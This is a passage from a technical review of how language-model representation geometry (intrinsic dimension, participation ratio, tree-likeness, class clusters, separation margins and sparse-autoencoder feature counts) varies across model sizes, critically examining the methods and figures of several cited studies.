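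They also computed the participation ratio but chose not to interpret it. In the appendix they write that it was lower than the TwoNN estimate, although it is higher in two of their figure captions. They regard the lower values as nonsensical because a surface can't have more intrinsic dimensions than the flat space that contains it. But that rule applies to the full number of directions, and the participation ratio is a soft count that can be much lower. The long rectangle described earlier, if filled with points, would have an intrinsic dimension of 2 but a participation ratio of about 1.02. A low participation ratio could mean that a few directions account for most of the variance, as they would in a model with rogue dimensions.

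Of the measurements, the participation ratio could best distinguish the wide-network limit from superposition. Unfortunately, Lee and colleagues plot it against width but give no slopes. The growth of the PCA count can't replace it, because the PCA count can double while the participation ratio stays at 4, as in the example with 500 and 1,000 minor directions.

### Other families, layers and token embeddings

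Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, compared a small and a large model in each of three families, using passages from Wikipedia. The estimates below are for the layer where the dimension peaks and for the final layer, with the small model first:

| Family | Width | Peak (TwoNN) | Peak (Levina–Bickel) | Final layer (Levina–Bickel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M and 1.5B | 768, 1,600 | 19.2, 20.2 | 23.1, 27.0 | 11.2, 14.7 |
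| OPT, 125M and 1.3B | 768, 2,048 | 19.5, 20.9 | 25.0, 29.1 | 15.4, 14.2 |
| Pythia, 160M and 1B | 768, 2,048 | 21.7, 22.1 | 27.0, 29.8 | 17.4, 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks rose by only 2% to 7% while the width at least doubled. Mabrok used about 1,800 hidden states per layer. If those states were independent, a TwoNN estimate near 20 would have a standard error of roughly 0.5. States from the same passage are not independent, so the true error is probably larger, and none of the three increases is clearly distinguishable from chance. However, all three are increases, like the one on the Pile.

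The Levina–Bickel peaks rose by 10% to 17% on the same hidden states, so the choice between two closely related estimators affects how constant the dimension appears across model sizes. The choice of layer affects this even more. From the small model to the large one, the dimension of the final layer fell by about a fifth in Pythia and rose by almost a third in GPT-2.

A wider survey is less informative about size. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, measured 28 open models on multiple-choice questions and simple reasoning tasks, again at the last token. The widths ranged from 768 to 4,096 and the estimated dimensions from 5 to 37, a range they say holds regardless of size. The states therefore fill a small part of the available space, but the dimensions of two sizes could still differ sevenfold within that range, and the models come from many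 families.

Joshi and colleagues also found that the dimension rises and falls at similar relative depths in different models, although larger models tend to peak earlier and end lower. If this pattern holds, an average over all layers, like the one Lee and colleagues used, could stay the same while the values at individual layers change. The absolute values in these studies are not comparable because the studies used different texts, and Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that even the variety of final words changes the estimate.

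The token embeddings behave differently from the hidden states. These are the starting vectors that a model stores for the entries of its vocabulary, so they are weights, and a researcher can measure them without running any text. Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, applied the Levina–Bickel estimator with five neighbours to nine Pythia models:

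| Model | Width | Estimated dimension | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 128 | 35 | 27.6% |
| 70M | 512 | 30 | 5.9% |
| 160M | 768 | 27 | 3.5% |
| 410M | 1,024 | 25 | 2.4% |
| 1B | 2,048 | 37 | 1.8% |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 32 | 1.6% |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 34 | 1.3% |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 78 | 1.9% |
| 12B | 5,120 | 122 | 2.4% |

Kataiwa and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the dimension increases with model size, while the redundancy, the share of the width in excess of the estimated dimension, settles at around 98% from the 410M model onward. The increase is uneven. The estimate falls from 35 to 25 over the four smallest models, rises to 37 at 1B, drops to 32 and 34 in the next two models, and then more than triples by 12B. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width, but their estimates differ by 16%, so something other than width also affects the estimate.

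Redundancy looks stable across models partly because it is always close to 100%. It fell only from 98.7% at 2.8B to 97.6% at 12B, but the share of the width in use almost doubled, from 1.3% to 2.4%. The apparent pattern also depends on which models are compared. Width and dimension both grow fivefold between the 410M and 12B models, so the dimension is almost the same share of the width in both. If only the 14M and 2.8B models are compared, the dimension itself is almost the same.

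These results are compatible with those for hidden states, because vocabulary vectors and sentence states are different sets of points. Wider models could well spread out their vocabulary vectors more while keeping sentence states in a similar arrangement. The Pythia family therefore has no single intrinsic dimension, even under one type of estimator.

### Whether the estimator could produce a flat line

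Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these estimators do not measure the dimension of neural representations. As part of their case, they drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of increasing dimension and found that TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator both underestimated the dimension, by an amount that grew drastically as it rose. For their random baseline, Kataiwa and colleagues drew 100,000 points from a normal distribution in 300 dimensions and got an estimate of only 130.

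The shortfall arises because even the nearest neighbours of a point are far away in many dimensions. With 5,000 points in a flat disc, the point nearest to the centre is typically at about 1% of the radius, compared with about 84% in a 50-dimensional ball. The neighbourhood of a typical point therefore extends past the edge of the cloud, where there are no points to count. As a result, the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than it would in a cloud without an edge, which lowers the estimate.

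This underestimation makes a flat line easier to obtain. If the true dimension rose from 100 to 200 between two sizes, the estimates would rise by less than that. Underestimation could plausibly hide a moderate rise, but hardly the 40-fold increase over the seven Pythia models that would occur if dimension grew in proportion to width. Even with the shortfall, the random vectors in 300 dimensions had an estimate several times higher than those for most language-model states.

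Schulte and Rügamer also fixed the true dimension at 50 and placed the ball in spaces with more and more coordinates. The estimates were too low throughout but barely changed. An estimator of intrinsic dimension should be stable in this way, so this is not an objection to the result of Lee and colleagues, but it does make their result less surprising. Adding coordinates has no direct effect on the estimate, so the estimate will stay about the same across model sizes unless the larger model arranges the same texts differently relative to their nearest neighbours.

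Dimension estimates can also be too high. Chun and colleagues added random noise to synthetic data of known intrinsic dimension and found that TwoNN overestimated it substantially. Noise spreads in every direction and most affects nearest-neighbour distances, which TwoNN uses. A language model's activations contain no measurement noise, but small variations unrelated to the structure of interest could have a similar effect. Underestimation and overestimation may each differ in size between a small and a large model.

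Schulte and Rügamer's main argument is a theorem about layers that never move two points to more than L times their original distance apart. If a certain number of small cells covers the points before such a layer, the same number of cells, each at most L times as large, covers them afterwards. As the cells shrink, the number needed therefore can't grow faster after the layer than before it, so the dimension can't go up. Most parts of a neural network satisfy the condition, and attention does too if its inputs are bounded, so the true dimension should stay level or fall from one layer to the next.

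The estimates change in the opposite direction in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer found this in image classifiers and, with 10,000 Wikipedia prompts, in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They conclude that the estimates are unreliable even for relative comparisons, because a bias that was the same in every layer would not have reversed the direction of change.

The theorem fits image classifiers better than it fits this use of language models. In a standard image classifier, each layer's representation depends only on the previous layer's. In a language model, the last token's state also depends on the states of all the earlier tokens, through attention. That state starts as just the last token's embedding and takes in information from the rest of the sentence over the following layers, so its dimension can rise without violating the theorem, which limits the dimension of all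 the token states taken together. The contradiction that Schulte and Rügamer describe is therefore much clearer for images than for the kind of measurement that Lee and colleagues made.

Another of their arguments applies only to language models. A language model has finitely many tokens, so its prompts of finite length can be listed one after another, and so can the hidden states they produce. Any set of points that can be listed this way has a dimension of exactly zero, so every positive estimate for a language model is wrong under this strict definition. Lee and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem in their appendix. They treat the estimate as the dimension the points would have if they had come from a continuous surface. This seems a reasonable defence, but it means the estimate describes a sample at a certain density rather than a fixed property of the model.

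Even if the estimates do not give the true dimension, they still reflect something regular. Schulte and Rügamer compared them with an entropy that measures how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions, and the two rose and fell together across layers. In the Pythia results, TwoNN stayed nearly flat while the 99% PCA count grew with width. These findings would be consistent if wider models mainly add directions with little variance, which affect the PCA count much more than the entropy. This is a guess, because Schulte and Rügamer compared layers rather than model sizes, but computing the entropy for several sizes would be an easy test.

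The TwoNN estimate stayed roughly flat across model sizes but changed with the texts, which is the best evidence that the estimator can detect differences. At every layer of every Pythia model, the estimated dimension of unshuffled sentences rose with the number of independent choices in them, from 3 to 4 to 6 to 12. In the three sizes that Lee and colleagues followed through training (410M, 1.4B and 6.9B), the gap between 12 and 3 choices settled at around 25, more than twice the largest change across all seven sizes in the table above. Shuffling the words lowered the TwoNN estimate but raised the PCA count, so TwoNN was not just a less sensitive version of the linear measure.

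The reply shows that the estimator responds to a change in the inputs, but not that its estimate equals the number of independent choices. A gap of 25 means that the estimate for 12 choices was above 25, more than double the number of choices. This is not necessarily an error, since a choice among 50 jobs may well vary along several dimensions inside the model, but it is more accurate to say that the estimate tracks the number of choices than that it recovers it.

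The ordering was also present before training, when the weights were random. Two sentences that share most of their words will have similar states in almost any network, so some of the agreement between model sizes probably comes from the texts. But about 1,000 steps into training, when performance on language tasks began to improve, the differences between the shuffled datasets shrank sharply in all three sizes, while those between the unshuffled datasets remained.

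The flat line is therefore unlikely to be purely an artefact. It is good evidence that models of very different widths give the same texts similar ratios of neighbour distances, as one would also expect from the data-manifold account. It is weaker evidence about the value of any underlying dimension, and it does not show how more distant texts are arranged.

### How width and sample size affect the participation ratio

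The participation ratio has a different problem, which can make a constant dimension appear to grow. Chun and colleagues studied it mainly for neuroscience, where researchers record some of the neurons in a brain area while showing an animal some of the possible images. They imagine an unlimited table with a row for every possible input and a column for every possible neuron. The experiment reveals only P rows and Q columns, and the usual participation ratio of this smaller table, which they call the naive estimate, is too low. On average it follows

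1/naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true.

P, Q and the true dimension combine like electrical resistors in parallel, so the smallest has the most influence on the result. The formula assumes that all three are large, that the data are centred, and that the rows have about the same length, as do the columns. A model with rogue dimensions clearly violates the last condition, so for language models the formula indicates the direction and rough size of the bias but can't correct it precisely.

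Suppose that the true dimension is 1,000 for every size of a family, and that a researcher uses 10,000 texts. For a model with a width of 768, the formula gives

1/10,000 + 1/768 + 1/1,000 ≈ 0.00240,

so the naive estimate is about 416. With a width of 4,096, the sum is about 0.00134 and the estimate about 744. The estimate has grown by almost 80% although the true dimension has not changed. It has grown much less than the width, which is 5.3 times as large, so the result looks like neither equal value nor equal proportion.

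The effect is larger when the dimension is closer to the width. If the true value were 20, the estimates would be 19.5 and 19.9, a negligible difference. Researchers can therefore ignore the width term when they find a participation ratio of a few dozen in models with thousands of coordinates, but not when they find one of several hundred.

Whether to correct for width depends on the question. Chun and colleagues point out that researchers can see every neuron in an artificial network, so correcting for missing ones should make no difference. If the aim is to describe how many dimensions one particular model's states fill, then 416 and 744 are close to the right answers, and the larger model does use more dimensions. The width correction makes sense if the claim is instead that both models are samples from the same unlimited population of neurons.

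The wide-network limit essentially fits this description, so the formula refines the prediction for the hypothetical models Small and Large, which have widths of 1,000 and 2,000. If the participation ratio in the limit is 300, it should be about 231 in Small and 261 in Large, even with unlimited texts. A modest rise with width is therefore compatible with the limit and is not evidence against a shared geometry.

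Using too few texts causes the opposite error. Suppose the true participation ratio is 400 in one model and 2,000 in another, and the researcher has 1,000 texts. Without the width term, the formula gives 286 and 667, so a fivefold difference shrinks to a factor of 2.3. Using the same number of texts for both models does not remove this bias, because a small sample lowers the larger value more.

Unlike the width term, this bias always needs correcting, since no researcher can run every possible text. It comes from terms in the calculation where the same input appears twice. Chun and colleagues remove it by averaging only over combinations of different inputs. They tested this on a Llama 3 model with a width of 4,096, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With smaller samples of the sentences, the naive estimate dropped, while the estimate corrected for missing inputs stayed nearly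 constant. Correcting only for missing neurons made almost no difference, as they expected.

With a tenth of the sentences, the naive estimate was far too low at every layer but still followed roughly the right pattern across layers. A small sample may therefore be enough to find the layer where the participation ratio peaks, though not its value there. Comparing model sizes requires accurate values, and therefore either the corrected estimator or many more texts than dimensions.

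## Distances, clusters and tree-likeness across sizes

Two models can have the same intrinsic and linear dimension and still arrange their points differently. Researchers have therefore measured other properties, such as how closely the distances resemble those in a tree, how tightly the states for a single word cluster together, and how far apart the most similar texts lie. Some of these numbers hardly change between model sizes and others change a lot. The results depend heavily on the layer, the kind of text, and the length the distances are divided by.

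### The four-point test for a tree

Sentences, programs and proofs have parts nested within parts, so a model might place their tokens like the leaves of a tree. The distance between two points on a tree is the length of the only path between them. Suppose that leaves a and b hang from one fork and leaves c and d from another. Every leaf's branch has length 1, and the branch joining the forks has length 3. Then a and b are 2 apart, as are c and d, and all other pairs are 5 apart. Four points can form two pairs in three ways, with these total distances:

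- ab + cd = 2 + 2 = 4
- ac + bd = 5 + 5 = 10
- ad + bc = 5 + 5 = 10

The two largest totals are equal because both pairings cross the middle branch twice. The same is true for any four points on any tree. For other arrangements, half the difference between the two largest totals, written δ, measures how far the arrangement is from a tree. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the totals are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41.

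If every distance doubles, so does δ, so researchers divide δ by the diameter, the largest distance between any two points. The square has a diameter of 1.41, which gives a ratio of 0.29. *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings* (2019) doubles this ratio to get a scale from 0, for a perfect tree, to 1.

### Tree-likeness in two sizes of Qwen2.5

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied the test to ten open models. (They are not the Yang and Hu who studied infinitely wide networks.) Each measurement compared tokens from one prompt at one layer, using 2,000 random sets of four. The prompts were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval), 1,267 pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) and 817 questions that test truthfulness (TruthfulQA).

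The models included two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, each in a base version and a version specialized in mathematics. These are the median ratios at the final layer, where lower values are supposed to mean a more tree-like arrangement:

| Prompts | Base 1.5B | Base 7B | Change | Math 1.5B | Math 7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.526 | 0.549 | +0.024 | 0.581 | 0.600 | +0.019 |
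| HumanEval | 0.655 | 0.676 | +0.021 | 0.600 | 0.694 | +0.093 |
| WinoGrande | 0.670 | 0.648 | −0.022 | 0.604 | 0.644 | +0.039 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.655 | 0.604 | −0.051 | 0.593 | 0.624 | +0.031 |

With all the prompts pooled, the median fell by 0.029 in the base models and rose by 0.035 in the mathematics models. The differences were much larger among the six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose pooled medians ranged from 0.429 (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) to 0.633 (Qwen2.5-Math-7B). Yang and colleagues conclude that parameter count alone does not reliably explain tree-likeness. That seems right, but it does not mean that tree-likeness is the same at both sizes.

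The pooled change in the base models is small partly because rises and falls offset each other. It also depends on the mix of prompts. WinoGrande and TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks on which the ratio fell, supply about three quarters of the prompts. If all four benchmarks counted equally, the average change would be only −0.007, and with just mathematics and code it would be about +0.02. Some mix of prompts would therefore give a change of exactly zero between these two models.

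The changes within a benchmark are sizeable compared with the variation among prompts. On TruthfulQA, the base models' median fell by 0.051, about the width of the range that holds the middle half of the prompts in the 1.5B model (0.628 to 0.680). On HumanEval, the corresponding ranges for the two mathematics models do not overlap. The order of the benchmarks also changed, with WinoGrande having the highest ratio in the 1.5B base model and HumanEval the highest in the 7B.

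The wide range among models of similar size shows that other factors have larger effects than size, but size may still have some effect. One of these factors is further training. On HumanEval, the ratio is 0.676 for the 7B base model but 0.438 for Qwen2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct, a version of the same size specialized in code.

The published values are also too large to have come from the published formula. Yang and colleagues define their ratio as δ divided by the diameter, with ordinary Euclidean distances. Jonckheere, Lohsoonthorn and Ariaei (2011) derived upper bounds on such ratios in various spaces. In Euclidean space, Ptolemy's inequality, which relates the sides and diagonals of a quadrilateral, implies that no four points can have a higher ratio than a square's, which is 0.29, or 0.59 on the doubled scale. Yet the final-layer medians go up to 0.694, and the medians in the middle layers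 of the 7B base model are above 0.99. If the calculation actually used differs from the formula only in scale, the comparisons still hold, but if it differs in a more basic way, they may not be comparisons of tree-likeness at all.

### Word clusters in Qwen3 and image clusters in DINOv3

Labels make clusters easier to compare, because a researcher can use the same groups in every model. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) ran language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. They recorded the hidden state of the token just before each content word and grouped the states by that word, so all states before a form of "friend" make up one class. They kept 320 classes, each with at least 1,000 examples, and used the same ones for every language model.

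The centroid of a class is the average of its states. The radius is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the states from their centroid, divided by the centroid's length. A radius of 2 means the states typically lie twice as far from the centroid as the centroid lies from the origin.

The tail parameter, ν, describes how often a state lies unusually far from its centroid in the direction of its own or a rival class's centroid. At large distances, the density of states is proportional to the distance raised to the power −ν, so extreme states are more common when ν is lower. Doubling the distance divides the density by about 4 million if ν is 21.9, but only by about 2,700 if ν is 11.4.

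Avidan and colleagues measured six sizes of Qwen3, a later family from Alibaba, and six of DINOv3, a family of image models that they tested on photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy is the share of examples that they could assign to the right class using only the centroids:

| Model | Radius | Tail parameter ν | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.98 | 21.9 | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.09 | 13.9 | 47% |
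| Qwen3-4B | 2.05 | 12.7 | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.12 | 11.3 | 54% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.10 | 11.3 | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.20 | 11.4 | 57% |
| DINOv3-S (21M) | 1.68 | 19.3 | 71% |
| DINOv3-S+ (29M) | 1.60 | 14.4 | 74% |
| DINOv3-B (86M) | 1.52 | 9.0 | 79% |
| DINOv3-L (300M) | 1.39 | 7.0 | 85% |
| DINOv3-H+ (840M) | 1.29 | 5.3 | 86% |
| DINOv3-7B | 1.50 | 4.5 | 86% |

As the parameter count in Qwen3 rose 53-fold, the mean radius rose unevenly by 11%, which for many purposes is close to constant. In DINOv3 the radius fell by almost a quarter over the first five sizes and then rose at 7B. The tail parameter fell in both families. In Qwen3 it halved between 0.6B and 8B and then stopped falling, so a comparison of only the 8B and 32B models would miss the change.

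The arrangement of states in Qwen3 also changes with model size, even though the radius stays nearly constant. Larger models were more accurate although their clusters were no tighter. The states in a class varied less in the direction of the strongest rival's centroid, relative to the direction of their own centroid. To test whether these directions matter, Avidan and colleagues randomly rotated the states of each class around their centroid. This left the radius and the distances between centroids unchanged but raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 54% to practically 100%. The errors therefore depend on the directions in which states vary, which the radius does not measure.

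Without labels, researchers also have to find the clusters, and the number they find can change even when the clusters persist. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities, which describe how a model responds to each token, and found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. It then tested whether these clusters persisted in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4B, by measuring conductance, roughly the share of a cluster's links to neighbouring tokens that lead outside the cluster. Conductance was about 1 for random sets of tokens and significantly lower for the Pythia-14M clusters in every larger model. Clustering tokens directly in the larger models gave only 241 to 358 clusters, but the drop may come from the method, because distances are noisier and susceptibilities harder to estimate in larger models.

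### Reasoning traces in two Llama models

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, argues that scale reorganizes reasoning in some domains and leaves it unchanged in others. Anderson compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct (width 4,096) with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (width 8,192). Each model generated up to 512 tokens of reasoning per problem, and Anderson recorded the final layer's state at every token.

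The main measure is a PCA count with a cutoff of 95%. The global count uses one state per problem, taken at the end of the prompt, and the local count uses the states within a single trace. Alignment is the average cosine between each trace's overall movement, from its first state to its last, and the mean direction of movement. It is 1 if all traces move in the same direction. The results for 8B and 70B were:

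| Domain | Problems | Global count | Change in alignment | Global count / local count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 → 274 | +0.22 | 9.82 → 0.98 |
| Science | 500 | 237 → 235 | +0.15 | 4.65 → 1.03 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 → 501 | −0.01 | 9.82 → 9.82 |
| Code | 164 | 115 → 92 | +0.18 | 1.12 → 1.10 |

Science is unchanged only in the global count, though Anderson describes both scientific and mathematical reasoning as geometrically invariant and legal reasoning as having "crystallized". Alignment for science rose by 0.15, and its 95% confidence interval (0.08 to 0.22) overlaps the one for law (0.14 to 0.30). The ratio in the last column fell sharply for both science and law. Alignment for mathematics did stay the same, but it started at about 0.95 and had little room to rise.

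The global count is also weak evidence about reasoning, because it describes the states before the model has written anything. It was exactly 501 for legal opinions in the 8B model and for mathematics problems in both models, although the texts are very different and one model is twice as wide as the other. Dividing the global counts by the ratios gives a local count of 51 in four of the eight cases. These coincidences suggest a limit or an error somewhere in the calculation. If the calculation capped the count at 501, both the fall in the count for law and the unchanged count for mathematics could be artefacts. Anderson's discussion also gives the ratio for law at 8B as about 1.1, not 9.82.

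The domains had very different sample sizes, and a PCA count must be smaller than the number of states, so it could not exceed 163 for code. The models also come from different Llama releases, so they differ in more than size. The study is therefore weak evidence that scale affects law and science differently. The changes in alignment are more believable, but they do not distinguish law from science.

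Anderson reports one universal constant, a cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps of a trace in every domain and at both sizes, and interprets it as a property of the transformer architecture. But unrelated states would give a cosine of about −0.5. If a trace passes through unrelated points A, B and C, its steps are B − A and C − B. B appears in them with opposite signs, so their inner product averages minus the variance of the points, while the squared length of each step averages twice the variance. The reported value is close to this baseline, so it is weak evidence about how the models reason.

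### Separation margins

Another way to summarize distances is to look at the texts whose states are closest together. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) collected 100,000 film reviews and web texts and cut them to the same number of tokens. For each text, von Strauss measured the distance from its last-token state to the nearest state of any other text. The separation margin is the first percentile of these distances, so 1% of the texts have a neighbour closer than that.

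Hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer, and the raw margins grow with them. To remove this effect, von Strauss divided each margin by the average length of the states at that layer. A model with a margin of 10 and an average length of 100 has the same normalized margin, 0.1, as a model with a margin of 30 and an average length of 300. Multiplying all the states by the same number therefore doesn't change the normalized margin.

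After normalization, the margins were roughly flat across layers. The curves for Qwen models from 0.5B to 3B lay close together, as did those for Llama 3 models from 1B to 8B, with a fairly constant gap between the families. The Llama models usually had larger margins. This is good evidence that family affected the margins more than size did in these models, although von Strauss shows the clustering in a graph and does not test it numerically.

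The normalized margin may be stable partly because it depends little on what a model has learned. In a small GPT-2 that von Strauss trained from scratch, it stayed at about 0.2 ± 0.04 from the random starting weights to the end of training. If training hardly changes the margin, similar margins in two sizes are weak evidence that the models have learned similar representations.

The raw margin is still the right measure for some purposes, such as judging whether hidden states can be stored at low precision. Rounding can make two texts' states identical if the errors are large compared with the distance between them. Rounding the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits produced 1,713 identical pairs, while rounding to 8 bits produced none. If two models have equal normalized margins but one has states three times as long, the same absolute rounding error is three times as large relative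 to the raw margin in the model with shorter states.

### How layer, domain and normalization affect the comparison

The geometry can change a great deal over one or two layers near the end of a model. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) computed the average cosine between random pairs of hidden states in five families. The average exceeded 0.85 at mid-depth in every model, so the states pointed in similar directions. In four of the families, including Qwen3, it dropped sharply in the last two layers.

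This matters for the word clusters because Avidan and colleagues measured each model at the layer where their classifier worked best. That layer was one before the last in Qwen3-0.6B and two or three before the last in the larger models. The smallest model was therefore measured within the sharp drop, and the larger ones just before it. About three quarters of the fall in the tail parameter occurred between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and some of it may be due to this difference in layers.

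Pairing layers by relative depth would not have solved the problem, because the chosen layers are already at almost the same relative depth: 96% in Qwen3-0.6B and 95% in Qwen3-32B. Relative depth may work better for layers farther from the output. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), the best layer for representing emotions was 39.3% of the way through Llama 3.2 3B and 37.5% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, though that is only one pair of models.

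The choice of layer can also hide a size effect. In the tree test, Yang and colleagues found most of the visible difference between the two sizes of Qwen2.5 in the first few layers and near the end. In the middle layers, both sizes had ratios close to 1. If the measure has reached its maximum there, this agreement is weak evidence that the two sizes have the same geometry.

The choice of text affects the ratio even before the first layer. In the token embeddings of Qwen2.5-7B, the median ratio was 0.310 for TruthfulQA and between 0.860 and 0.905 for the other three benchmarks. By the final layer, TruthfulQA's ratio was between those of MATH500 and WinoGrande. A domain effect at one layer may therefore partly reflect the words and format of a benchmark, and it can disappear or reverse at another layer.

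Normalization removes only some of the differences between models. If a model adds the same long vector to all its states, the distances between states stay the same, and so does the diameter used in the tree test. But the states and centroids usually become longer, which lowers the normalized margin and the class radius. For example, if a centroid has length 1 and its states typically lie 2 away from it, the radius is 2. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to every state lengthens the centroid to about 1.41 and reduces the radius to 2/1.41, which is also about 1.41.

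Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine between the last-token states of different prompts of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models but 0.8 in a Pythia model. For two states of equal length, the distance divided by that length is the square root of 2(1 − cosine), or 1.26 for a cosine of 0.2 and 0.63 for 0.8. Typical normalized distances could therefore differ by a factor of two between families even if their states are arranged the same way around their average. This might explain the gap between Qwen and Llama in the margin study. Subtracting the average state before computing the lengths would test that explanation.

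## Counting features in models of different sizes

Researchers compute distances and dimension estimates directly from the hidden states, but to count features they first have to train an SAE or a similar network and then count its latents. The count therefore depends on how they train that network as well as on the model, and the training choices can easily matter more than model size.

### What a count of latents depends on

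Dictionary size limits the count, since an SAE with 16,384 latents can't separate more than 16,384 features in any model. With a larger dictionary, a broad latent often breaks up into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The count can therefore rise with dictionary size even if the model doesn't change.

Some latents also stop activating during training. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. They cite an earlier dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own largest dictionary, for OpenAI's GPT-4, about 15 million of 16 million (93%) were alive, so the smaller dictionary had more live latents. The two models differ, but the training method could explain the gap, since up to 90% of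 latents died in some of their tests without measures to prevent it.

The number of live latents also depends on how much text the researcher checks. A latent that is active once in 20 million tokens on average has a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens and a 99% chance in a sample of 100 million. The count also depends on how long the SAE trains. For GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needed to converge grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so an SAE with ten times as many latents needs about 4.5 times as many tokens. If a researcher trains both SAEs on the same amount of text, the larger one may be further from convergence.

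Using L0 instead doesn't avoid these problems, because the researcher largely sets it in advance. Counting only the latents that affect the output has a separate problem involving L0, which is discussed in a later section.

### Larger GPT-4-type models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues asked how many latents an SAE needs to reconstruct hidden states to a given accuracy, rather than counting features. They used models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They ran each model on texts of 64 tokens, took the hidden states from a layer five sixths of the way through, and rescaled every state to length 1. Their SAEs keep the k largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, so L0 is exactly k, which was 32 for every model in this comparison. The normalized error is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the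 average state.

At k = 32, larger models in this family needed more latents to reach the same normalized error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The design, which uses one family, one relative depth and one value of k, is strong for its time. But having more features is only one of several reasons larger models could need more latents.

Larger models might instead have more features active at once. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of one of 100 possible "topic" vectors and one of 100 possible "style" vectors. An SAE that can use two latents per token needs 200 latents to reconstruct every state exactly, while an SAE that can use only one needs 10,000, one for each combination. The model has 200 features in both cases. If a larger model combines more features on each token, an SAE limited to 32 latents per token may have to store combinations, and would then need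 a larger dictionary even if the total number of features has not changed.

Gao and colleagues' own formula for GPT-4 shows how much k matters. It gives the normalized error L for n latents as

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k).

The second term is a floor on the error, which adding latents does not lower. At k = 32, the floor is about 0.20 and the rest of the error falls as n^(−0.16), so halving that part takes about 70 times as many latents. At k = 128, the floor is 0.18 and the exponent is −0.22, so halving that part takes only about 23 times as many. Since k changes how quickly the error falls within a single model, a slower fall in a larger model could mean that k = 32 is too small for that model.

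Another possibility is that larger models have more activity without sparse structure. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors with 768 coordinates, which contain no features. The error fell as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 states of similar dimension. Halving the error would take about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 and more than 30 million times as many for the noise. If unstructured variation made up a larger share of the states in larger models, it would produce the pattern that Gao and colleagues found. In Pythia, the PCA count grows with width, which fits this explanation because 32 latents would have to cover more and more minor directions, but it fits a growing number of real features equally well.

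The length of the texts also affects the result. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct, and suggest that this is because those tokens' hidden states contain more features. They also say that 64 tokens may be too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. The short texts could therefore have hidden some of the difference between the larger and smaller models.

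Even the largest dictionary did not show how many features GPT-4 has. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden states with reconstructions from the dictionary's 16 million latents, its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The dictionary was missing much of what GPT-4 uses, but some of its latents may have been fragments of a single feature, so the true number of features could be above or below 16 million.

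### How one curved feature can use many latents

The number of latents differs most clearly from the number of features when a feature has more than one dimension. For example, a model might represent the time of year as a position on a circle. This is one feature, but an SAE can describe it only with straight directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that they divided it into arcs, with different latents active on different arcs. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents all used their latents on the same circle, and the loss kept falling slightly until the SAEs had dozens of latents.

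This becomes a problem when an SAE has a limited number of latents for many features, because dividing a common feature more finely may reduce the loss more than representing a rare one. Michaud and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model. Feature i appears with frequency p proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and giving it n latents reduces its loss per appearance to n^(−β). One more latent reduces the total loss by about βp·n^(−β−1). At the optimum, this saving is equal for all features, so n is proportional to p^(1/(1+β)).

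If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, common features take up most of the latents, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

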